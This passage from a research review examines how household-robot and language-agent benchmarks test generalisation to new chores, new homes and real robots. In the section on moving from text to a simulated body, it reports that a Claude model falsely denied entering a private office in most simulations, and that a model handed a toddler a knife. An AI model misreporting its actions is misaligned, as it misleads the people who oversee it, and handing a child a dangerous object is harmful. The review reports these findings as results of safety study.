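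| Test set | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | GPT-6.1-Sol (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 68.7% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| New examples of familiar kinds of object | 48.1% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| New combinations | 37.5% | 22.1% | 34.7% |
| New kinds of object | 18.6% | 26.1% | 52.4% |

π0.5 lost 31.2 points on new combinations, while GPT-6.1-Sol lost 6.5. The new combinations are somewhat harder, then, but most of π0.5's loss seems to come from relying on what it practised. On new kinds of object, π0.5 lost 50.1 points and GPT-6.1-Sol gained 11.2. The VirtualHome test gave the opposite result for new objects, where the untrained agents lost as much as the trained ones. "New objects" can therefore mean a harder set of tasks in one benchmark and a real failure to generalise in another, and it takes an untrained agent to tell them apart.

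GPT-6.1-Sol is an imperfect comparison because its success rate varies widely by type of task. On the training tasks, it succeeded in 64.1% of pick-and-place episodes, 26.5% of those that involve passing an object from one hand to the other, and 13.1% of those that involve moving parts such as drawers. If the test set with new kinds of object contains more pick-and-place tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol's score would rise for that reason alone. It also attempted each task only 10 times, compared with 50 for the trained policies. But the 61-point difference between the two changes is too large to be entirely due to chance, and a test set with easier tasks should have helped π0.5 as well.

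### When is a task with familiar parts new?

Most of the held-out tasks in these studies recombine things the agent has practised. RoboCasa365's untrained combinations use the same eight kinds of skill as its trained ones. SCOPER's longest tasks chain its ordinary chores together, and the second Watch-and-Help test set mixes activities that appeared only separately in training.

There is a good case for counting held-out tasks as new even if they only recombine familiar steps. Trained agents do measurably worse on them, sometimes even when an untrained agent does not, so the new combination must cause some of the difficulty. Housework also consists largely of recombining familiar steps. Someone making their first trifle already knows how to open a packet, pour custard and put a bowl in the fridge. If such combinations didn't count as new, hardly any chore would be new to an adult.

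The argument against recombination tests is that they can't reveal missing skills. A robot that combines its eight skills perfectly still can't iron a shirt if ironing requires a ninth. The designers choose the skills before they choose which combinations to hold out, so a perfect score on the held-out combinations would show that the robot can do anything those skills allow, but not how much of housework they cover.

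Whether a combination is new also depends on the agent. The search in TESS-GPT solved every task in the error analysis when given the correct goal, correct rules for every action and unlimited time. For a program like that, each template is a set of predicates to make true, so it doesn't matter which templates were held out.

In a held-out task, a control policy may fail at the transition between two steps even if it can do each one. Suppose a robot has practised opening a cupboard with an empty gripper and has also practised carrying a cup. A new chore requires it to open the cupboard while holding the cup. Both steps are familiar, but the arm now starts in a different position and the cup blocks part of the camera's view.

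So tasks "made of known parts" vary widely in difficulty, and a single score for unseen tasks doesn't show where in that range they fall. It would help if benchmarks listed whether each held-out task has a new kind of step, a new join between two steps, a new goal condition, or only new objects. MESA comes closest to doing this, though its new combinations include both new pairings of objects and longer chains. Such a list would probably change how readers interpret Jang and colleagues' 62 new instructions.

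### Can any household task be new to a large pretrained model?

A task is held out relative to a particular training set. LID's training set is 3,000 VirtualHome tasks, and anyone can check that the new templates are missing from it. GPT-4.1's is a vast, unpublished collection of text that surely covers washing plates and may well include material from VirtualHome, which has been public since 2018. The TESS paper points out that "seen" and "unseen" shouldn't mean much for its untrained agents, because they learned nothing from the benchmark's training set.

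This limits what ReAct's score can show. ReAct did about as well on new task types as on familiar ones, perhaps because GPT-4.1 can work out an unfamiliar chore or because none of the chores was unfamiliar to it. LID can still be compared with ReAct, because the comparison only requires an agent that is equally familiar with both groups of templates.

Whether a robot reasons out the steps of a chore or recalls them from text it was trained on matters more when we use its score to predict success on chores outside the benchmark, because a model that relies on memory will do best on the chores people write about most. It matters less if the question is only whether the robot can wash plates, since a person who wants clean plates won't care how the robot came up with the steps.

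Writing new household tasks doesn't solve the problem as it might in mathematics, where researchers can set a question that didn't exist when the model trained. A newly written request to wash a plate still describes a chore that existed before training.

The rules of a particular simulator can still be new to such a model. The action rules that GPT-4.1 wrote for TESS-GPT were mostly right, but they missed some special cases. They let the agent operate things with both hands full, open a dishwasher while it was running, and switch on appliances that weren't plugged in. In the error analysis, correcting the rules raised success from 82.0% to 92.5%. Real homes have special cases too, such as a cupboard door that sticks or a tap that turns the wrong way.

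Movement may be another example. Wilcox and colleagues took versions of three control policies that had been trained on a large set of real-robot recordings and tested them in one-armed MESA without further training. The best of them, π0.5, completed only 1.8% of the intermediate steps, even though the tasks included chores as familiar as putting an apple on a tray. The policy may have failed because the images and robot were simulated, so this doesn't prove that the movements were new to it.

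For a model trained on text about nearly every common chore, the best held-out tasks may be ones that depart from how people usually do things. A benchmark could specify a home where clean cups go in the oven and bread is kept in a locked drawer, then test whether the agent follows those rules or puts everything where most people would. This would lose some realism, but less than it might seem, because most households have at least one arrangement that visitors would find odd.

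## Whether more varied training tasks produce wider ability

Trained agents often do worse on chores left out of their training, as LID did in the VirtualHome test. The obvious remedy is to train them on a wider range of chores. Researchers can test this by varying the training tasks and keeping the test the same. Ideally they also hold the total amount of practice constant, because adding 100 kitchens usually also adds the episodes set in them, and an agent might improve from the extra practice alone.

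Training tasks can vary in their rooms, objects or goals. An agent that has put hot potatoes on counters in 1,000 kitchens has experienced many rooms but only one goal. There is a fair amount of evidence about varying rooms and objects, but few experiments vary the number of goal templates while holding the amount of data constant.

In an early test in ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues trained their text agent on all six templates for 50,000 episodes and varied how many different games, or task instances, those episodes came from. An agent trained on few games quickly did well on them but scored zero on evaluation, while training on more games improved results in both familiar and new rooms. The number of episodes was always the same, so the agents with few games had evidently memorised them. A new game can bring a new room, object or pairing, and this experiment doesn't show which of these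 helped.

### More rooms

Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, varied the number of houses. Their program, which also generated some of SCOPER's houses, varies the layout, furniture, small objects, colours and lighting. They trained agents to find a named kind of object in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated houses, then tested all of them in four other sets of homes:

| Training houses | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | ArchitecTHOR | HM3D |
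|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5% | 28.7% | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 42.0% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 33.1% | 53.0% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 44.5% | 64.9% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

Each agent trained until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes, so the 10-house agent had learned its own houses as well as the others had learned theirs. On the first two test sets, every tenfold increase in houses added 11 to 13 points. The last gain of about 12 points took 9,000 more houses, which would be a lot of work to build by hand.

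The results are much less regular on HM3D, a set of 3D scans of real buildings. Increasing the number of training houses from 100 to 1,000 halved the success rate there. All 10,000 generated houses draw on the same library of 1,633 household items, so they may vary a lot in layout but still look very different from the scans. In a separate test on HM3D, further training in HM3D's own scenes raised success from 9% to 53%.

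The goal in this experiment never changed, and the agent didn't have to pick anything up. Training in more houses made it better at finding things in unfamiliar houses, which is useful for nearly every chore, but that isn't evidence that it would be better at a new kind of chore.

### More objects

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) varied rooms and objects separately. They started with π0.5, the control policy from the BEHAVIOR contests, and trained it further on picking up objects in simulated homes. They used between 1 and 144 training tasks, and the largest set covered 12 objects in 12 scenes each.

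Practice on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects, but practice on more tasks made it better. At best, its success rate was 58 points above π0.5's for familiar objects in new scenes and 39 points above it for new objects. Part of this gain could come from extra practice, because the robot made 200 attempts at each task and so made 144 times as many with the largest set of tasks as with the smallest.

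A second experiment deals with this problem. One group of robots practised with a single object in more and more scenes, and another practised with more and more objects in one scene each. At the same number of tasks, both groups had the same amount of practice. Adding scenes improved performance in new scenes sooner, while adding objects improved performance on new objects more. However, training on more objects eventually beat π0.5 on both tests, while even 16 scenes hardly improved performance on new objects. The researchers think this is because a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object often needs a different grip.

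The choice of training objects seems to matter as much as their number. Success with forks and knives rose once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip, and levelled off when Korniak and colleagues added less similar objects. With one training method, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, mainly when they added bottle-shaped objects such as soap dispensers. With another, it stayed around 10%, well below π0.5's starting rate. The researchers also tried LIBERO, whose tasks differ more from one another, and found forgetting there but no comparable gains on unseen tasks.

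*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that robots learning from demonstrations generalised better when the demonstrations covered more objects or more environments, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed roughly constant. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies to throw away rubbish or fetch drinks and tested each on 16 unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar place. Adding more training objects always helped, but by less each time.

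### More goal templates

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) comes closest to testing goal variety directly. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained language models on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for success and lets it find the steps by trial and error. Each training set had 1,000 tasks, drawn from one, four or six templates. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 300 demonstrations, because it couldn't do any of the tasks without them.

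| Training set | Success on Pick & Place | Success on all templates |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 44% | 47% |
| Pick & Place | 63% | 59% |
| Four other templates | 82% | 80% |
| All six templates | 76% | 74% |

The last column overstates the benefit of variety, because the agent trained on four templates had practised most of the kinds of chore in the test, while most were new to the agent trained on one. The Pick & Place column is better evidence, because the four-template agent had no Pick & Place tasks in its reinforcement learning, yet it beat the Pick & Place specialist by 19 points. With 100 episodes per test, that gap is unlikely to be luck, but the 6-point drop from four templates to six easily could be.

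The four-template agent may have done better because it trained on four templates or because some of them were harder. Heating a potato and putting it on a counter requires everything Pick & Place does, plus using the microwave. An agent trained on 1,000 heating tasks alone might do just as well, and without that comparison we can't attribute the improvement to the number of templates. The description of the training sets also doesn't match ALFWorld. It lists a "cook" template that ALFWorld doesn't have, and 1,000 Pick & Place tasks where ALFWorld has 790. The result is encouraging but needs to be replicated.

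Another experiment by Wang and Ammanabrolu shows that a fixed budget can be spread too thin. It uses TextWorld, the text-game engine beneath ALFWorld, and games with either many rooms or many objects. The test games had both:

| 5,000 training episodes per round | Success with 8 rooms and 12 objects |
|---|---|
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 51% |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 27% |
| Half of each | 34% |

Training only on many rooms gave the best results, equal to those from training on the test setting itself. The mixture was more varied, but it gave the agent only half as much practice with the most useful games.

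ALFWorld's original all-template agent, which did worse than the single-template specialists, had a similar difficulty. It succeeded in 16% of its training episodes, compared with 27% to 60% for the specialists, so it hadn't learned the chores it practised, let alone anything broader. Newer agents use language models that start with far more knowledge of kitchens, which probably explains why they could benefit from a mixture of tasks.

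*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) compared ways of choosing a smaller training set from a large collection of robot recordings. With new objects and surroundings, choosing individual episodes gave a score of 0.28, choosing by task gave 0.22, and choosing by scenario gave 0.15. The study concludes that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills. That may be right for tests that change the surroundings, but variety of skills could easily matter more in a test of new chores.

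### Why practising one chore can improve others

Practising one task template sometimes helps a great deal with the others. *ADIAS* (2026) improves an agent's harness by testing it on practice tasks. After practising only on 153 Clean & Place tasks, the agent succeeded in 126 of ALFWorld's 134 unseen episodes (94.0%). Only 31 of the 134 are Clean & Place, so the agent must have succeeded in at least 95 of the other 103 (92%).

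This is probably because the language model already had the knowledge needed to cool a lettuce. It still had to learn ALFWorld's commands, a sensible way to search a room and perhaps some persistence, which any template can teach. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that learns procedures from practice tasks. One of the models it tested scored 94.0% after practising on 30 tasks, and also 94.0% after practice that left out every two-object task. More varied practice can add little to a model that is already this capable.

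Weaker models can fail at new tasks when they lack that knowledge. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, only on Pick Two & Place. When its prompt described each command in one line, it succeeded in 0% of Cool & Place tasks. With the same training tasks, success rose to 51.4% when the prompt explained what each command was for and how it fitted into a task, and each step listed the commands that would currently work and what the agent was holding.

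Nothing in Pick Two & Place requires a fridge, so the agent has to learn about cooling from somewhere else, such as its earlier training or its prompt. (The list of working commands also makes every chore easier, so some of the 51 points don't reflect better transfer.)

The way an agent practises also affects how well it handles new types of task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on four ALFWorld templates and tested them on the other two. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 58.1% on Cool & Place and 36.0% on Pick Two & Place. The meta-RL method gave agents up to three attempts at each training task, had them write a reflection after each failure, and rewarded them for eventually succeeding. Those agents scored 81.0% and 50.2%. They had learned to use a failed attempt to find out what works, a skill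 that transfers to new tasks more easily than knowing how to do a particular chore.

### Agents trained on ALFWorld and tested elsewhere

All of these tests use household chores or similar tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a wider range in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small language model, by reinforcement learning in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld; WebShop, where the agent looks for a product that fits a description; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target; and SciWorld, where the agent does experiments in a simulated laboratory. They had first trained the model on examples from every environment except Sokoban.

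| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every agent improved greatly in the environment it trained in and got worse in all the others. ALFWorld training nearly halved success in SciWorld, although SciWorld also involves finding, moving and heating things. Overall, the ALFWorld agent retained the least of its ability in other environments.

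Liu and colleagues suggest that the damage an environment does depends on how much the agent has to read at each step and how much planning a task takes. ALFWorld's descriptions average 1,572 characters, about half the length of those in the other three environments. Realism seems to matter less, since an abstract box puzzle preserved more ability than simulated housework did. These are guesses from only four environments, and the researchers call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

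The agents also differed in how much they had learned, which could explain part of the ranking. When the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for longer, until it too scored 82.5% in its own environment, it still did better than the ALFWorld agent on WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), but its lead in SciWorld disappeared (9.7% against 10.0%).

The evidence for the amount of reading is better because the researchers changed it directly. They added irrelevant remarks, such as that the wall was blue, to half of the training episodes. This raised the ALFWorld agent's success in SciWorld from 10.0% to 12.5% and made no real difference on WebShop. For the WebShop agent, it raised success in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, which is above the starting point. So an easily added kind of variety, with no new goals, can reduce the damage and occasionally produce a gain.

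Reasoning in words before each action did far more to preserve the agents' ability on other tasks. In a version of the experiment without the initial examples, an ALFWorld agent that acted without reasoning scored slightly higher on ALFWorld than one that reasoned, 77.0% against 73.0%. On WebShop it scored 0.8% against 15.2%, so choosing between the two by ALFWorld score alone would favour the agent that generalised worse.

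Another study suggests that learning to predict the results of actions helps agents on unfamiliar tasks. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained an even smaller model on ALFWorld and tested it on WebShop, where it succeeded in 5.7% of tasks, compared with 10.8% for a version that also learned to predict the result of each action. The average partial-credit score rose much more, from 13.2 to 44.8, so the second version was mostly getting closer to the right product without buying it. We can't tell whether ALFWorld training itself helped or hurt, because the model's score before training isn't available.

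Many papers report scores on both ALFWorld and WebShop, but good scores on both are evidence of transfer only if the agent trained on just one of the two benchmarks. *SkillRL* (2026), for example, reports 89.9% on ALFWorld and 72.7% on WebShop but does not present these results as a test of transfer.

Transfer can fail even between closely related games. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model on 3,553 ALFWorld demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning in TextWorld. Its performance quickly collapsed, probably because the behaviour it had learned in ALFWorld conflicted with what TextWorld required.

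Some of those habits are as superficial as using particular command names. Kim and colleagues trained agents on all six ALFWorld templates, then tested them on the same kinds of chore with commands renamed and regrouped, so that "Go", for example, became one option of a command called "ReceptacleControl". With one-line descriptions of the commands, an agent trained by a common reinforcement-learning method succeeded in 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model. The success rate of another agent, trained with a different method and the fuller prompt, fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%. An ALFWorld agent that fails at shopping or laboratory work may therefore be planning badly, or just typing commands that only work in ALFWorld.

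## Whether simulator results carry over to physical control and real homes

If renaming a few commands can undo much of what an ALFWorld agent has learned, transferring that learning to a household robot should be harder still. The robot has to carry out steps as well as choose them, and it has to work in a real room instead of a simulated one. Researchers have measured the effects of both changes, though usually on only a few tasks.

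### From text to a simulated body

As mentioned earlier, ALFWorld's all-template agent succeeded far less often in the visual simulator than in text. If every chore lost the same share of its successes along the way, text scores would at least show which chores an agent does best. The results that Shridhar and colleagues report for their single-template agents suggest otherwise:

| Template | Text | Simulated body, perfect perception and movement | Simulated body, real detector and planner |
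|---|---|---|---|
| Cool & Place | 91% | 27% | 19% |
| Heat & Place | 83% | 60% | 16% |
| Clean & Place | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| Pick Two & Place | 65% | 29% | 8% |
| Pick & Place | 50% | 31% | 24% |
| Examine in Light | 39% | 12% | 0% |

Cooling is the easiest template in text but the second hardest in the middle column. Pick & Place ranks fifth in text and first in the last column. The rank correlation between text and the last column is only 0.26, where 1 means identical orders and values around 0 mean unrelated ones. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on six templates with about 20 episodes each. Still, someone who used the text scores to choose a chore for the robot would have chosen cooling, which the robot failed four times out of five.

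One reason is that heating, cooling and cleaning each take only one command in text. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the successes on heating tasks remain in the middle column, while most of those on cooling tasks disappear.

Text was still useful for training. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent on 50,000 episodes in text and a second agent on 50,000 episodes in the visual simulator, then tested both in the simulator with perfect perception and movement. In new rooms, the text-trained agent succeeded in 34.3% of episodes and the simulator-trained agent in 23.1%. In familiar rooms, the text-trained agent succeeded in 27.1% and the simulator-trained agent in 33.6%, which suggests that the simulator-trained agent had overfitted to its training rooms. The gap in new rooms is 15 episodes out of 134, so some of it may be due to chance.

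Good behaviour in text can also fail to carry over to controlling a robot. In the simulated-robot experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the model that brought a toddler a knife may have misread the scene. It is harder to attribute another failure to poor perception, because Fable 5.1, another Claude model, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. A household benchmark could miss both failures, because its goal conditions describe where objects end up. If the goal was to deliver a knife, a robot that handed it to a toddler might pass.

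These aren't real-world rates, as the researchers warn, and splitting the risk in two shows why:

chance of failure per request = chance that the situation arises × chance of failure once it has

The experiment measures how often the robot fails once the knife situation arises, but not how often requests create that situation. If one request in 10,000 did (an invented figure), a 30% failure rate would mean three failures per 100,000 requests. A physical robot might also fail more or less than 30% of the time, because it sees and moves differently from the simulated one.

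### Language models in control of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models write and run code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model gets five practice episodes of each of ten tasks and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes, which vary the room, lighting, layout and details such as which melody to play. Each episode is worth up to 100 points, with partial credit.

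| Model | Score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Astra's score is weaker evidence of housework ability than it seems, because 40 of its 61 successes came from four tasks. Three were playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and Astra succeeded at these every time. The fourth was navigation, where Astra, like every other model, walked to its goal in every episode without moving a package.

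The other 21 successes came from six tasks: a chess puzzle, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, loading a washing machine, pouring water for coffee and watering plants. Some of those successes may have been chess puzzles, so Astra succeeded in at most 21 of 50 episodes of the five tasks that resemble chores. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes to the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

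The new scenes make this a better test of generalisation to new rooms and layouts than most, but the model has just been trained on every task in it.

A month earlier, Artificial Analysis published a test of language models on physical robot arms. Comparing the two rankings wouldn't reveal much about the simulator, because the robots differ too. A model could drop from first place to third just because it is bad at coordinating two hands. A fair comparison would test the same robot on the same tasks in simulation and in the physical world. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design. In it, language models controlled several simulated bodies, including a four-legged robot, and a real four-legged robot, using methods that ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

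Scores also depend on the feedback a model gets from the software around it. When the organisers of a simulated contest called RoboColiseum withheld feedback on how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese press account. A simulator can supply this feedback exactly, whereas a physical robot has to estimate it from its sensors.

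In the same contest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra nearly tied, at 76.28% and 75.99%. All four general models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions, but one of those policies, Paimon, beat them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to hold the handles.

### The same apartment, simulated and real

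Li and colleagues tested one robot on the same task in a mock apartment and in a BEHAVIOR-1K scene made from a scan of that apartment. The task was to collect empty bottles and cups and throw them in a bin. The physical robot was a Tiago, which has two arms and a mobile base. It had a map of the apartment, an object detector and the same motion-planning algorithm as the simulated version. In some runs, the policy trained in the simulator chose the order of skills, such as driving to a table or picking up a cup. In others, a person chose it.

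| Setting | Who chose the skills | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Trained policy | 50 | about 40% |
| Real apartment | Person | 27 | about 22% |
| Real apartment | Trained policy | 26 | 0% |

Choosing the wrong skill accounted for 44% of the trained policy's errors in the real apartment. Li and colleagues trace these errors to differences between real and simulated images. The real camera captured scenes with both bright and dark areas poorly, and the grain and shine of the wooden tables didn't match the simulation. The policy had no successes in 26 runs. Its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, but that is far below 40%.

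Using a physical robot probably lowers the success rate by more than the 18 percentage points between the policy's 40% in the simulator and the person's 22% on the robot. Most of the simulated failures came from the policy's choices, so a person choosing the skills in the simulator would presumably have scored well above 40%.

Small errors are enough to cause a drop of that size. The task takes at least 16 skills in a row, and if each one works 91% of the time:

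0.91¹⁶ = 0.22

Grasping caused about 40% of the failures in the real apartment, whoever chose the skills, but none in the simulator, where objects stick to the hand. The physical robot also sometimes stopped slightly out of position and then couldn't reach the object. That couldn't happen in the simulator, which always gave the robot its exact position.

A check within the simulator suggested the same weakness. Making the simulated robot carry out its full movements, instead of jumping straight to the end of each one, lowered success on this task only from 42% to 36%, but realistic grasping lowered it to zero. Designers can use checks like this to learn which shortcuts matter before they buy a robot, although this evidence comes from one task in one apartment, with learning algorithms that are now old.

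### Whether simulators rank robots correctly

A simulator that gets success rates badly wrong could still be useful for choosing between policies. Suppose three policies score 80%, 60% and 40% in simulation, then 40%, 30% and 20% in a real kitchen. Every score has halved, but the order is the same and the correlation is 1. Researchers have to run several policies in both settings to find out whether real results follow this pattern. Li and colleagues ran only one trained policy in both, which is too few to calculate a correlation.

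In 2020, Kadian and colleagues ran nine navigation agents in a physical laboratory and in a simulated copy of it. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls, which a real robot can't do. When the researchers adjusted the settings, the correlation rose to 0.84. A few settings can evidently determine how well a simulator ranks agents. But these agents only had to reach a given point, so the result doesn't show whether a simulator can rank robots that have to handle objects.

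Such a study also needs reliable real scores. RoboArena ranks policies by having volunteers compare pairs of them, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams left many of their assigned comparisons unfinished. The leaderboard now marks models with few results. Noise from having few results lowers the correlation between simulator and real scores. If half the variation in real scores is luck, even a perfect simulator would be expected to correlate with them at only about √0.5, or 0.71.

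The policies are also changing fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five robot benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share took a year to rise from 17% to 25%, then rose to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, though most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. A simulator that ranked last year's control policies correctly might not rank language models correctly, because they make different mistakes.

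### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, tested its own model, Helix 2.5, in the largest recent trial in real homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the model completed 56% of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, while a version without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented the homes, all in the San Francisco Bay Area.

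There were three chores. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, gives the conditions for success:

| Chore | What the robot had to achieve |
|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | Put away all 13 to 15 toys |
| Folding towels | Fold the towel completely and put it in the basket |
| Making a bed | Pull the pillows and the corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave it flat |

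Trials earned no partial credit and failed if a person had to step in for safety. A robot that puts each of 14 toys away 96% of the time would clear the whole room only 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴). A partial-credit score like BEHAVIOR's would give the same robot about 96%, so Figure's 56% isn't comparable with a q-score or with Astra's 71.0.

爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials and that the evaluation was blind. Figure's previous model needed training data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that model had achieved at a single site, but in homes it had never entered and with half as much data for adapting it to the chores. This is good evidence that what a robot learns about a chore can carry over to a new home.

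The version that scored 9% had the same design and the same training on the three chores as the stronger one, but it started from random weights. The 47-point gap therefore shows that pretraining on Figure's data is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the starting points used for other robot models. Figure's previous model, for example, started from an existing vision-language model.

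Figure calls the test zero-shot, a term that usually means no training on the test's own tasks. Here the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new, but the model had trained on all three chores in other places. The chores also appear in the human-behaviour dataset, where each makes up at most 1.9% of the data. Even so, 1.9% of one day's recordings would be more than 900 hours, since 腾讯科技 reports that the dataset grows by about 35 minutes of recorded experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day.

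The robot succeeded in more than half of its trials in places it had never seen. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model can't generalise at all, which is too strong as a claim about homes. Whether the robot could take on a new chore is unknown, because the trials didn't include one.

The method used earlier for goal templates shows how lopsided the evidence is. Assume that the robot's success rate varies by 20 percentage points (one standard deviation) from home to home, and by the same amount from chore to chore. The luck of which homes and chores Figure happened to choose then adds this much error to the overall score:

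homes: 20/√30 = 3.7 points
chores: 20/√3 = 11.5 points

The second figure is optimistic because it is calculated as if the three chores were a random sample of housework, and a company is unlikely to pick chores its robot can't do. Renting another 30 homes would reduce the first error but not the second.

A trial of new chores could use the same 30 homes. A resident of each would choose a chore on the day, without telling the company beforehand, and judge the result, since nobody would have written goal conditions for it. Scoring would be slower and less consistent than in a simulator. But with 30 different chores, the error from the choice of chores would also fall to 3.7 points.
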